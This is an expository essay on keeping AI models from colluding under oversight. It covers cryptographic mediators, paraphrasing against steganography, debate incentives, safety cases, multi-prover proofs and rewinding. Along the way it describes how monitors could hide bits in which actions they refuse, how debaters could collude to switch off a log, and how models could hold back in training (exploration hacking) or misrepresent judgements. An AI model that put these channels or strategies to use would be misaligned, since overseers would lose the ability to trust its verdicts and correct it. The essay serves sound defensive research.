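Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008), criticize envelopes, and the physical ballot box that Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali used in a later design, for having no good digital counterpart. Someone would have to control the marks on the envelopes and even their temperature. The paper's alternative is to send every message through a mediator that adds its own randomness.

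At each of the ten places in the approval note, the mediator tosses a coin to choose between the two words. The reader is then equally likely to receive any of the 1,024 versions, whichever one the reviewer chose. The mediator has removed the hidden message without having to detect it, and the reader still learns that the change is approved.

Alwen and colleagues show how to do this for a commitment, which works like putting a value in a locked box and opening it later. The sender locks a value m using a random number r, which gives c = Com(m, r). The sender could hide ten bits in c by trying about a thousand values of r until c began with those bits. The mediator therefore locks c inside a second box, c′ = Com(c, r′), using a random number r′ that the sender does not know, and the receiver sees only c′. To open the commitment, the sender reveals m and r to the mediator, who gives the receiver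 m and a proof that c′ contains a commitment to m. The proof does not reveal r, so the sender cannot hide anything in r either.

In 2009, *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extended the method to any joint computation. Each party sees only fresh commitments to the others' messages and computes its own next message jointly with the mediator. The 2008 design let a party send information by choosing when to quit, about 10 bits if it could quit in any of 1,024 rounds. The 2009 protocol reduces this to one bit. After a party quits, the mediator continues with dummy messages, so the others learn at the end that someone quit, but not who or when.

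If the mediator is dishonest, the parties can collude through it, but the protocol keeps the ordinary guarantees of MPC, so the mediator cannot read an honest party's input or falsify the result. An auction by an Israeli health fund shows how this could work in practice. The insurers bidding for the contract sat in separate rooms, after a search for phones, while an auctioneer went between rooms collecting bids and reporting results. A server could have done the auctioneer's job.

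A mediator may still let parties communicate more than they otherwise could if they already have another channel. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) describes a mediator that stores a 256-bit message from one party, gives that party a random 128-bit password, and releases the message to anyone who supplies the password. Without outside contact, the second party has practically no chance of guessing the password. But if the first party can send it 128 bits some other way, it can send the password, and the second party can then retrieve all 256 bits of the message. The paper therefore sets a stricter standard, under which running the protocol must not let the parties communicate more than they already could. AI models that write to the same files or use the same tools may well have an outside channel of this kind.

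In *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020) call the earlier set-ups "arguably unrealistic". They replace the mediator with trusted hardware devices and a broadcast channel, and they fine parties that quit.

### What a mediator could remove from an argument

For arguments in ordinary language, the natural mediator is a program that paraphrases each message before passing it on. Paraphrasing could remove signals carried by word choice, spelling, layout and sentence length. The program could also remove signals in the timing of messages by holding them for a fixed time.

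The mediator could do much less about the choice of arguments. Suppose a reviewer knows ten valid objections to a change and has room for three. There are 720 ways to pick three in order, so the choice can carry about 9.5 bits. If the mediator always lists objections by line number, 120 possibilities remain, or 6.9 bits. To remove the rest, the mediator would have to choose the objections itself, which is the reviewer's job, or make the reviewer list all ten. Listing all ten gives the reader seven more objections to get through, and the mediator has to know that there are ten.

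Whether two sentences make the same argument is a matter of judgement, unlike whether two cryptographic commitments contain the same value, which is a mathematical fact. A paraphraser might treat "this is probably safe" and "this is safe" as interchangeable, though the difference could decide the case. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that a paraphrase can leave hidden content in place and can also delete legitimate steps of reasoning. They measure hidden content by how much more a text helps a reader who knows the secret code than a comparable reader who doesn't. On a toy task about coin flips, they trained a paraphraser that nearly closed this gap while keeping the text useful to the first reader. That is encouraging, but the task has a short correct answer that can be used to check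 that nothing was lost, and a long argument about the safety of a piece of code usually doesn't.

The paraphraser also needs randomness that the author cannot predict. Alwen and colleagues prove that any device able to support every kind of joint computation, in their sense, must have its own randomness. An author with a copy of a predictable paraphraser could test drafts until one produced a paraphrase with the intended signal, unless the paraphraser turned all equivalent drafts into the same text. Letting authors reject bad paraphrases also reopens the channel, because an author who wants to send one bit can keep rejecting paraphrases until one happens to carry it, which takes two attempts on average.

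If the paraphraser is a language model, it is one more party that might collude. The cryptographic mediator cannot falsify a result because it has to prove that it handled each message correctly. No comparable proof exists for a paraphrase, so a dishonest paraphraser could weaken an objection without anyone noticing.

Fixed forms avoid the problem of judging equivalence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system in which one model may question another that has read untrusted text, but the answers must be of a set type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whereas free text has no limit. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) combines restricted message formats with checks by a verifier. The agents' lowest utility score was 0.886 in strict synthetic tests and 0.434 on broader tasks with open models. Some of that difference reflects variation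 between models and tasks, so it does not cleanly measure how much the restrictions reduced utility.

Limiting a monitor to yes-or-no answers removes the reasons the overseer may need to check the monitor. Many such answers together can also carry a hidden message. A monitor that refused seven of 720 actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot, could send about 54 bits through its choice of which seven, if it chose them without regard to whether the refusals were right. Lepinski and colleagues found the same problem in games of unlimited length, where players can leak any secret through their moves. They proved that some of these games have no collusion-free protocol using broadcasts and envelopes. A monitor can also let a bad change through without any hidden channel, simply by approving it, because any mediator has to pass on the approval.

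## Debate and opposed interests

A mediator cannot stop a monitor from approving a bad change, but debate tries to remove the motive for doing so. A debater that fails to expose its opponent's lie gives up a win. If both debaters act only to win, each will expose the other's lies, so an overseer may not need an honest model.

The argument that debaters have no reason to collude has four premises:

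1. The payoffs of the two debaters sum to zero.
2. The models pursue those payoffs and share no other aim.
3. Refuting a lie is easier than telling one.
4. Training brings the models to the game's equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone.

Debaters may have a reason to collude if their payoffs do not sum to zero or if they share another aim. Even when the debaters are rivals, the judge can accept a lie if lies are hard to refute or if training stops short of the equilibrium.

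### Payoffs that sum to zero

Suppose the winner of a debate receives 1 and the loser −1. Their payoffs always add up to 0, so any deal that makes one debater better off makes the other worse off.

Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates does not change optimal play. In a repeated zero-sum game, a debater does at least as well by treating each debate as separate. If Alice let Bob's lie pass today and Bob did the same for her tomorrow, each would average 0, which two evenly matched rivals get anyway, and whoever was due to lose today would do better by exposing the lie.

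The payoffs may stop summing to zero if a debater can tamper with them. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the system running the debate so that both sides win forever. They argue that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt, but the opponent would then be giving up an endless run of wins for a single win.

### A benefit the debaters share

A designer decides how to score a debate but does not control everything the models value. Suppose the writer and the reviewer at the payment-software company debate each change before a judge, and both prefer to leave less of their activity on record. A change that switches off the log then benefits both, whoever wins the debate, so their total gains do not sum to zero even though their scores do.

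In a simple version of this situation, each debater chooses whether to attack the other's false claims. If neither attacks, they take turns winning, so their scores average 0, and each also receives an outside benefit of g = 0.2 per round. If only one attacks, it wins and the benefit stops. If both attack, they win equally often and receive no benefit.

| | Bob goes easy | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|
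| Alice goes easy | 0.2 each | Alice −1, Bob 1 |
| Alice attacks | Alice 1, Bob −1 | 0 each |

In a single round, Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma. Alice does better by attacking, whatever Bob does. She gets 1 instead of 0.2 if he goes easy, and 0 instead of −1 if he attacks. The same holds for Bob, so both attack and get 0, although each would get 0.2 if both went easy.

Repetition offers a way out of it. Let each debater value a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. A debater that keeps colluding can expect

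g + dg + d²g + … = g/(1 − d).

A debater that attacks gets 1 once and nothing afterwards, because the other attacks from then on. Collusion therefore holds if g/(1 − d) is at least 1. With g = 0.2, this requires d to be at least 0.8. If d is the chance that the two meet again, d = 0.8 means five rounds on average, and five rounds at 0.2 add up to 1, the same as one win. With g = 0, collusion never holds, which agrees with the argument about repeated zero-sum games.

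This calculation assumes that a debater decides whether to attack before it knows who is due to win the round. If the debaters take turns winning in a fixed order, the one due to lose has a stronger incentive to attack. Its scores under collusion are −1, 1, −1 and so on, with a discounted total of −1/(1 + d). The condition becomes g/(1 − d) − 1/(1 + d) ≥ 1, so if g = 0.2, d must be at least about 0.87.

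A benefit that the debaters receive whatever they do has no effect on collusion, because attacking each other would not end it. A benefit of 1 or more per round can sustain collusion even between debaters that will never meet again. For smaller benefits, a designer can try to lower d by changing the pairings. Irving and colleagues suggest using a different pair of debaters at every step, so that a later debater has no motive to defend an earlier one's lie. The judge then has to score each step, which may be much harder than scoring a whole debate. Payments and penalties from outside the debate could also determine whether the debaters collude.

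Nobody knows how large g is for real models. The critics that Potter and colleagues tested protected their peers without being promised anything in return, which suggests that g is not always zero. But those critics were not rewarded for catching a peer's mistakes, so the experiment does not show how many wins a debater would give up.

Debaters may also be able to pursue a shared aim without throwing any debates. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that when several accurate arguments are good enough to win, a debater can choose among them to serve a second goal. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the debate is not about the cause. In their mathematical model, a small bias in each round barely changes the debater's chance of winning, but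 the information it conveys builds up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias as well as single errors, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more to check. However, an opponent that cares only about the verdict has little reason to object to accurate evidence. If both debaters share the second goal, pursuing it may not lower their scores at all, so they would not need to meet the condition on g and d.

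### Whether a lie is easier to refute than to tell

Rivalry between debaters helps the judge only if the truth has an advantage. Irving and colleagues assume it does, but say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. In their experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else of the image. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels it saw, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying debater could change its answer during the debate instead of having to name a false digit in advance. Lying was harder in this experiment than in ordinary language because the debaters could not fake a pixel.

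Irving and colleagues also proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge has time to test whether one number is prime, but not to test them all.

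1. Alice has to divide her count between the numbers 0–7 and 8–15. She says 4 and 3.
2. Bob knows that 8–15 contains only two primes, so he challenges the 3.
3. Alice divides the 3 into 1 for 8–11 and 2 for 12–15. Bob challenges the 2.
4. Alice divides the 2 into 1 for 12–13 and 1 for 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15.
5. Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15, the judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and she loses.

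Each step halves the range, so a debate about a billion numbers would need only about 30 steps.

If Bob colludes, he challenges 0–7 in the second step, where Alice told the truth. She can also answer every later challenge truthfully. The judge ends up testing 7, finds that it is prime, and accepts the false total. In logical notation, a two-step debate establishes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has a statement x that convinces the judge H on question q whatever Bob replies. If Bob colludes, it establishes only ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y), which means that some pair of statements convinces the judge, and such a pair may exist for a false claim too.

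Honest debaters can also lose because they run out of turns. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing facts. Suppose the question is whether an even number of four switches are on, and each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater reveals three switches, and the liar reveals only irrelevant facts. Without the fourth switch, the judge knows no more about the answer than before. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, the debate favours the truth, because either debater can reveal them all without the other's help. This guarantee needs only one debater that wants to reveal the truth, but two colluding debaters could both withhold the same switch.

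Limited computing power also creates the problem of obfuscated arguments. Alice can break a false claim into a hundred hard subclaims, one of which is wrong. Bob may be sure that a flaw exists but be unable to find it, and perhaps Alice cannot find it either. If Bob has to guess, he has a one in a hundred chance of being right. Three later protocols try to solve this problem.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. The judge needs a person's opinion on only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The paper guarantees that an honest debater on the correct side (Alice if the claim is true, Bob if it is false) wins with high probability against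 any opponent. This guarantee does not cover a debate in which both are dishonest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that removes the heavy burden of writing everything out. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and a revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give many of the subclaims low estimates, and she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

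However, Alice may also lose with a true claim if small changes in the probabilities of her subclaims would overturn it. This makes the protocol less useful, but it remains as safe because an honest Bob still wins on average against false claims. The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the reply that earns him the best score. If Bob has another aim, he might choose a different reply.

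*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol with a stronger guarantee. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob can win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

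Alice must then defend the paper Bob picks in the same way, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of picking correctly at each of three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 300 runs would give a 99% chance of exposing it, whereas checking everything would mean judging almost a million claims.

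Under this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, which means that on every question, and not just on average, it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. But a dominant strategy is the best choice for a debater acting alone. In the table above, attacking is also a dominant strategy, yet both debaters would prefer that they both go easy. If the debaters care only about their scores, no joint plan can raise their total, but none of these theorems rules out a joint plan that brings them a gain from outside the game. In the example with the papers, Bob would only have to pick a paper that really supports Alice's claim and pretend he had picked it at random.

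However, the overseer may not need a model to play Bob in this protocol. Bob only has to know how much the conclusion depends on each paper, not which papers Alice is wrong about. If a trusted program can calculate this and make the random choice, Alice has nobody to collude with, and the guarantee still holds whatever she does. Interactive proofs with a single prover likewise rely on random challenges from the verifier.

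### What training has to achieve

An equilibrium helps the overseer only if training reaches it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could keep training from doing so. Both models learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because training no longer includes any, and then one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes breaks such cycles.

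Training could also break up collusion. It reinforces whatever raises a model's score, and the outside benefit g is not part of the score. If a colluding debater attacked even occasionally, it would win those rounds, and training would make attacks more frequent. But collusion can survive training if the models never try attacking. The designer could not detect the collusion from average scores, because rivals and colluders both average 0.

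Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, identify exploration hacking as a major gap in their argument. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. For example, it may withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can safely be put to a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent inside an AI company, which might sabotage research by producing false results. The sketch makes four claims:

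- Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
- At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The first claim requires evidence that the models have not passed up large rewards by avoiding certain strategies, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. The same test could reveal that Bob had been holding back against her, but only if the extra training gets him to try attacks he had avoided.

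The judge could also collude. In most training debates a model would stand in for the human judge, and Buhl and colleagues consider that it might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps together with the agent. They suggest testing whether the judge model can deceive in this way. It is unclear whether a sufficiently capable judge could pass that test.

The payoffs may disappear after training. When a model trained with doubly-efficient debate is in use, no person scores the debate, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects. Neither debater wins or loses anything, so Bob objects only if he learned the habit in training. Buhl and colleagues avoid this by continuing to train during use. Every answer and action of the agent goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the models at regular intervals.

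They also limit the agent to working in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The agent sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeated debates protect against chance errors, but colluding debaters could pass the same bad paper each time. The resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the runs might still coordinate without exchanging messages, because they all use the same underlying model.

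They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and they limit it to uses where a few errors do little damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because developers present them after building a system, to justify its deployment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries instead use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce its hazards. For debate, that would mean looking for signs of collusion during training, when developers can still change the design.

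### Giving up opposition

Opposition can make a debater defend an answer it might otherwise have recognised as wrong. In a July 2026 conference paper, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when the models try to resolve their disagreement. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. From three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions, they kept 620 on which the two models in a pair had given different answers and exactly one was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

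In the debates, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the consultants looked for the point that had led them to different answers, and after each exchange either could adopt the other's answer. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. In a third condition, the judge read arguments from consultants that had not seen each other's.

| What the judge received | Average judge accuracy |
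|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A standard debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
| A disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of question set, judge and consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. A judge that always adopted the answer of the better consultant in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than judges were with any of the methods.

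This did not test the argument from opposed interests, because nobody had trained the models to win debates and one of them always had to defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues intended debaters to choose their own positions, and allowed both to argue for the same answer.

Judges in disagreement resolution rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. In roughly a third of cases, the consultants agreed on the wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, the conversation between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lowered judges' accuracy to about 38%, compared with about 57% when they read the two models' separate arguments.

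Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones. But the two methods differ if only one consultant is dishonest. In a debate, the honest consultant keeps objecting to the end, whereas in disagreement resolution the dishonest consultant may persuade the honest one to change its position, and the judge then sees two models in agreement.

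The methods also differ when both models favour the same false answer. In a debate scored as a zero-sum game, either model could win by exposing the other, so they have reason to collude only if the shared benefit outweighs that win. In disagreement resolution, they lose nothing by agreeing, and the judge can't distinguish their agreement from an honest one. The 12.9 points that disagreement resolution gained over debate are an estimate of how much opposition reduces performance when the models are honest. An overseer could try to keep some of that gain by letting two models settle on an answer and rewarding a third for each flaw it finds, but this helps only if the third doesn't also favour the false answer.

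## Provers that cannot talk to each other

An overseer who suspects every available model may still use them, as long as they cannot communicate while the overseer questions them. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced a type of proof based on this idea. A prover is a party with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. All the provers may be dishonest, and they may plan together for as long as they like before the questioning starts. After that, each prover's answers can depend only on the claim, the plan and the questions it has received. The soundness error is the highest probability with which dishonest provers can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

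Ben-Or and colleagues wanted cryptography that did not depend on assuming that some computational problem is hard. They assumed instead that the provers cannot talk to each other, and proved that every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, has a multi-prover proof that reveals nothing about the solution. With a single prover, cryptographers knew how to do this only by making a hardness assumption.

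### How separate questioning catches a lie

Police interview suspects in separate rooms for much the same reason. Two suspects with a false alibi can agree in advance on the restaurant and the food, but they may contradict each other when a detective asks where the waiter stood. Provers with unlimited time can prepare an answer to every possible question, but they have to settle this table of answers before they know which questions the verifier will pick. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser made this precise in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* by relating isolated provers to a written proof that the verifier samples at random. The method works for claims where every table that supports a falsehood contains a contradiction.

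Two provers, Alice and Bob, claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The claim is false, because the map has four regions and each borders the other three. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random, asks Alice for the colours of the two regions it separates, and asks Bob for the colour of one of those two, also chosen at random. To pass, Alice's two colours must differ, and Bob's must match the colour Alice gave for the same region.

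If Alice and Bob could talk, Alice would tell Bob which border she had been asked about, and they would pass every time. Without that information, Bob has to answer from a plan that gives each region a colour. With four regions and three colours, at least two regions must share one, say the second and third. The verifier picks the border between them one time in six. Alice then has to name two different colours, so she contradicts Bob's plan on at least one of the two regions, and the verifier asks Bob about such a region at least half the time. Each round therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/12, and 53 rounds bring the soundness error below 1%.

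If only one of a map's million borders had a conflict, this test would almost never find it. Later proof systems fix this by making the provers encode their answers so that any false proof is wrong in many places.

Two copies of a model resemble provers that agreed on a plan beforehand, because they share knowledge and habits and each can often predict what the other would say. This weakens most oversight schemes, but the soundness error of a multi-prover proof already accounts for the best plan the provers could have made. The overseer therefore doesn't need either model to be honest, as a corruption threshold would require, or the two models to have opposed interests.

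Even when the provers cannot talk to each other, the claim must be one for which the verifier can check their answers against a rule. The verifier of the map knows that neighbours must have different colours. If an overseer asks two copies of a model whether a change to the payment software is safe and both say yes, the answers agree, and the overseer has no rule to check them against.

### Isolation is not independence

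Two isolated players can give perfectly correlated answers if they agree on a list of coin tosses beforehand and both read from it. The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows how much such a plan can achieve, and that isolation alone does not limit players to that much.

A referee sends Alice and Bob one random bit each, and each replies with a bit without seeing the other's. They win if their replies match, except when both received a 1, in which case they win if their replies differ. If both always reply 0, they win in three of the four cases, or 75% of the time.

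No plan wins more than 75% of the time. Suppose one won in all four cases. Alice's reply to 0 would have to equal both of Bob's replies, so his two replies would be equal. Alice's reply to 1 would have to equal Bob's reply to 0, and therefore also his reply to 1. But when both receive a 1, their replies have to differ. Choosing between plans at random does not help, because the average of their win rates cannot exceed 75%.

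Players who share entangled photons win about 85% of the time. Each measures the polarisation of one photon from a pair prepared so that measurements at the same angle always agree. Alice measures at 0° if her bit is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. Bob measures at 22.5° if his bit is 0 and at −22.5° if it is 1. In the three cases where they need the same reply, their angles differ by 22.5°, and their results agree with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854. When both bits are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the results disagree with the same probability. Each player's two possible replies are equally likely whatever bit the other player received, so no message has passed between them.

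A proof system that is sound against provers with a shared plan may therefore fail against entangled ones, even though neither pair can communicate. Models on ordinary computers have no entanglement, so the 75% limit applies to them. But preventing two models from communicating does not make their verdicts independent evidence. The map test avoids this problem because the verifier never counts agreement alone as support. It asks questions whose answers cannot all be consistent if the claim is false.

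### Keeping provers apart

Physics can guarantee isolation if the provers answer quickly enough. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues demonstrated this in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, published in Nature in 2021. They placed two provers 60 metres apart, each next to its own verifier, and had them prove that they knew how to colour a large network with three colours. The verifiers asked their questions simultaneously and accepted only answers that came back before a signal from the other prover could have arrived, which would take at least 200 nanoseconds. The whole proof took about a second with off-the-shelf equipment, and it also worked at distances of 400 metres or more.

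This method would not work for language models, which are far too slow. If a model needs one second to answer, its copy would have to be 300,000 kilometres away, most of the distance to the Moon. Models have to be isolated by controlling the machines they run on, including the network, shared files and any tools that both can reach. The verifier must also avoid passing information between them, because a question to Bob that depends on Alice's answer may reveal what Alice was asked.

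### Cross-examination in debate

Barnes and colleagues brought isolation into debate to deal with ambiguity. Suppose a debater defends switching off the log of outgoing transfers by saying that the change "leaves monitoring in place". If the opponent points out that the log is off, the debater answers that "monitoring" meant the alarms for failed payments. If the opponent then says that nobody could trace a theft, the debater returns to the broader meaning and says that monitoring is still in place. Each answer is plausible, and the judge may not notice that the meaning has changed.

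With cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment just after it made the claim. The copy has not seen the later exchange, so it cannot choose its answer to suit what came up there. It has to say whether "monitoring" includes the log. If it says yes, the claim is false, and if it says no, the argument that a theft could still be traced fails. Cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same class that multi-prover proofs reach, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

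Holland and colleagues analyse a simpler protocol with the same name. One model reports the probability that the next step of a computation will have a given outcome, and the cross-examiner either accepts the report or stops the debate and disputes it. The verifier checks only the disputed report.

In both versions, the opponent decides whether to challenge, so a colluding opponent can defeat them. But the technique does not need an opponent, because an overseer could question the earlier copy directly.

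### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which must be truthful. Their paper *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) shows how an overseer can check some computations with a single model.

Interactive proofs with a single prover date from the 1980s, but the best-known results require a full mathematical description of the computation. Oversight often depends on human judgement, which nobody can describe that way, so theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) proved that the single-prover result for all of PSPACE fails for almost every oracle, and extended their results to multi-prover proofs. The corresponding result for debate holds with an oracle, which is one reason researchers turned to debate.

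No single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the oracle is a person who judges whether each of a contract's 10,000 clauses is faulty, and the question is whether the number of faulty clauses is even. One wrong judgement changes the answer, so the overseer would have to check all 10,000.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. (A wrong answer may lead the computation to ask different questions later. The later answers then count as wrong only if they are wrong for the questions it actually asked.)

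For example, suppose a model claims that most of the 10,000 payments in an archive had proper approval, when only 4,000 did. To support the claim, it needs a list of all the payments that marks at least 5,001 as approved, so at least 1,001 entries must be false. If a person checks 44 of the 10,000 entries at random, the chance that all of them are correct is below 1%.

But this works only if the model fixes its list before it receives the person's choice of entries to check. Otherwise it could give true answers for those 44 payments and still report a false total. The overseer also has to know that the whole list adds up to the claimed result.

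One of Chen and colleagues' protocols solves this with a cryptographic commitment. The model sends a short fingerprint of its whole list, proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result, and then reveals the entries that the overseer picks. The number of human judgements depends on ε, not on the length of the list. However, the protocol relies on the hardness assumption that the model cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint. The paper also has protocols that need no such assumption, but in those the overseer's computing time grows with the number of oracle answers.

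### Rewinding one model

Unlike a verifier in ordinary cryptography, an overseer who controls the machine a model runs on can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then has no memory of the first question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) uses this ability in place of the cryptographic commitment.

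In the map example, a single model could play both Alice and Bob. The overseer asks it for the colours on either side of a border, restores it to its state before that question, and asks for the colour of one region. The second answer cannot depend on which border the overseer first asked about, just as if a different prover had answered in a separate room.

The protocol for robust computations works as follows:

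1. The model carries out the whole computation and records every step, including each question to the oracle and its answer. It encodes the record so that any two different records would differ in a large fraction of their symbols. It keeps this long string to itself, and the overseer saves the model's state.
2. The overseer checks that the string encodes a valid computation with the claimed result. It does this by asking for a few symbols, and restores the saved state before each question.
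3. The overseer picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers with the model's help, and puts the same questions to the oracle.
4. The overseer accepts only if the record passes the check and all the sampled answers match the oracle's.

The full protocol uses several such strings, one after another, and the overseer saves the state after each.

The overseer can accept a false claim in three ways. The check may fail to detect that the string doesn't encode a valid computation, with probability at most 1/12. The model may mislead the overseer about the contents of the string, also with probability at most 1/12. Or the record may contain false oracle answers that the overseer's sample misses. Sampling about 1.8/ε answers keeps this probability at or below 1/6. The three add up to a soundness error of at most 1/3.

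With ε at 10%, one run takes 18 questions to the oracle. Five runs reduce the soundness error to 1/243, or about 0.4%, for a total of 90 questions. The guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power, so it needs no hardness assumption.

### What a second prover would cost

Guan and colleagues prove that one rewindable prover and several isolated provers can verify the same problems. Any multi-prover proof becomes a proof with one rewindable prover, as with the map, and the soundness error stays the same. Going the other way is more expensive. Two isolated provers can stand in for a rewindable one if the first answers all q of the verifier's questions and the second answers just one of them, chosen at random. The verifier rejects if the two disagree. If the original soundness error is e, the new one is at most

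1 − (1 − e)/q.

The error rises because the first prover remembers everything it has been asked. It can adapt one answer to the earlier questions, and the second prover exposes this only if the verifier asks it that same question. With e = 1/3 and q = 10, the bound is 1 − (2/3)/10, or about 0.933. Bringing the bound below 1% then takes 67 independent repetitions of 11 questions each, or 737 questions in all. With rewinding, five repetitions of ten questions each are enough.

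Rewinding also reduces the prover's work. When Guan and colleagues used rewinding instead of cryptographic commitments in Flock, a fast existing system for proving that ordinary computations are correct, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from a smaller safety margin. A prover that uses cryptographic commitments can try many false proofs offline until it finds one that would pass, but a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees.

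### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a classifier as the oracle. Like the judge in Irving and colleagues' debate experiment, the classifier sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The claim was that it would choose a particular digit for most of a collection of random six-pixel views of one image. The collections ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million) views.

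The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries to the classifier at every size. For the largest collection, this was about 840,000 times fewer than checking every view. The number stayed nearly constant because the robustness, ε, was about 0.3 at every size. If 30% of the answers are false, the chance that 80 random checks miss them all is 0.7^80, or less than one in a trillion.

Computing time improved much less. The verifier was slower than evaluating all the views directly until there were about seven million of them, and at the largest size it took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These comparisons put the protocol at a disadvantage because the experimenters had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was just a table lookup. If every query required a person or a large model, the number of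 queries would matter most.

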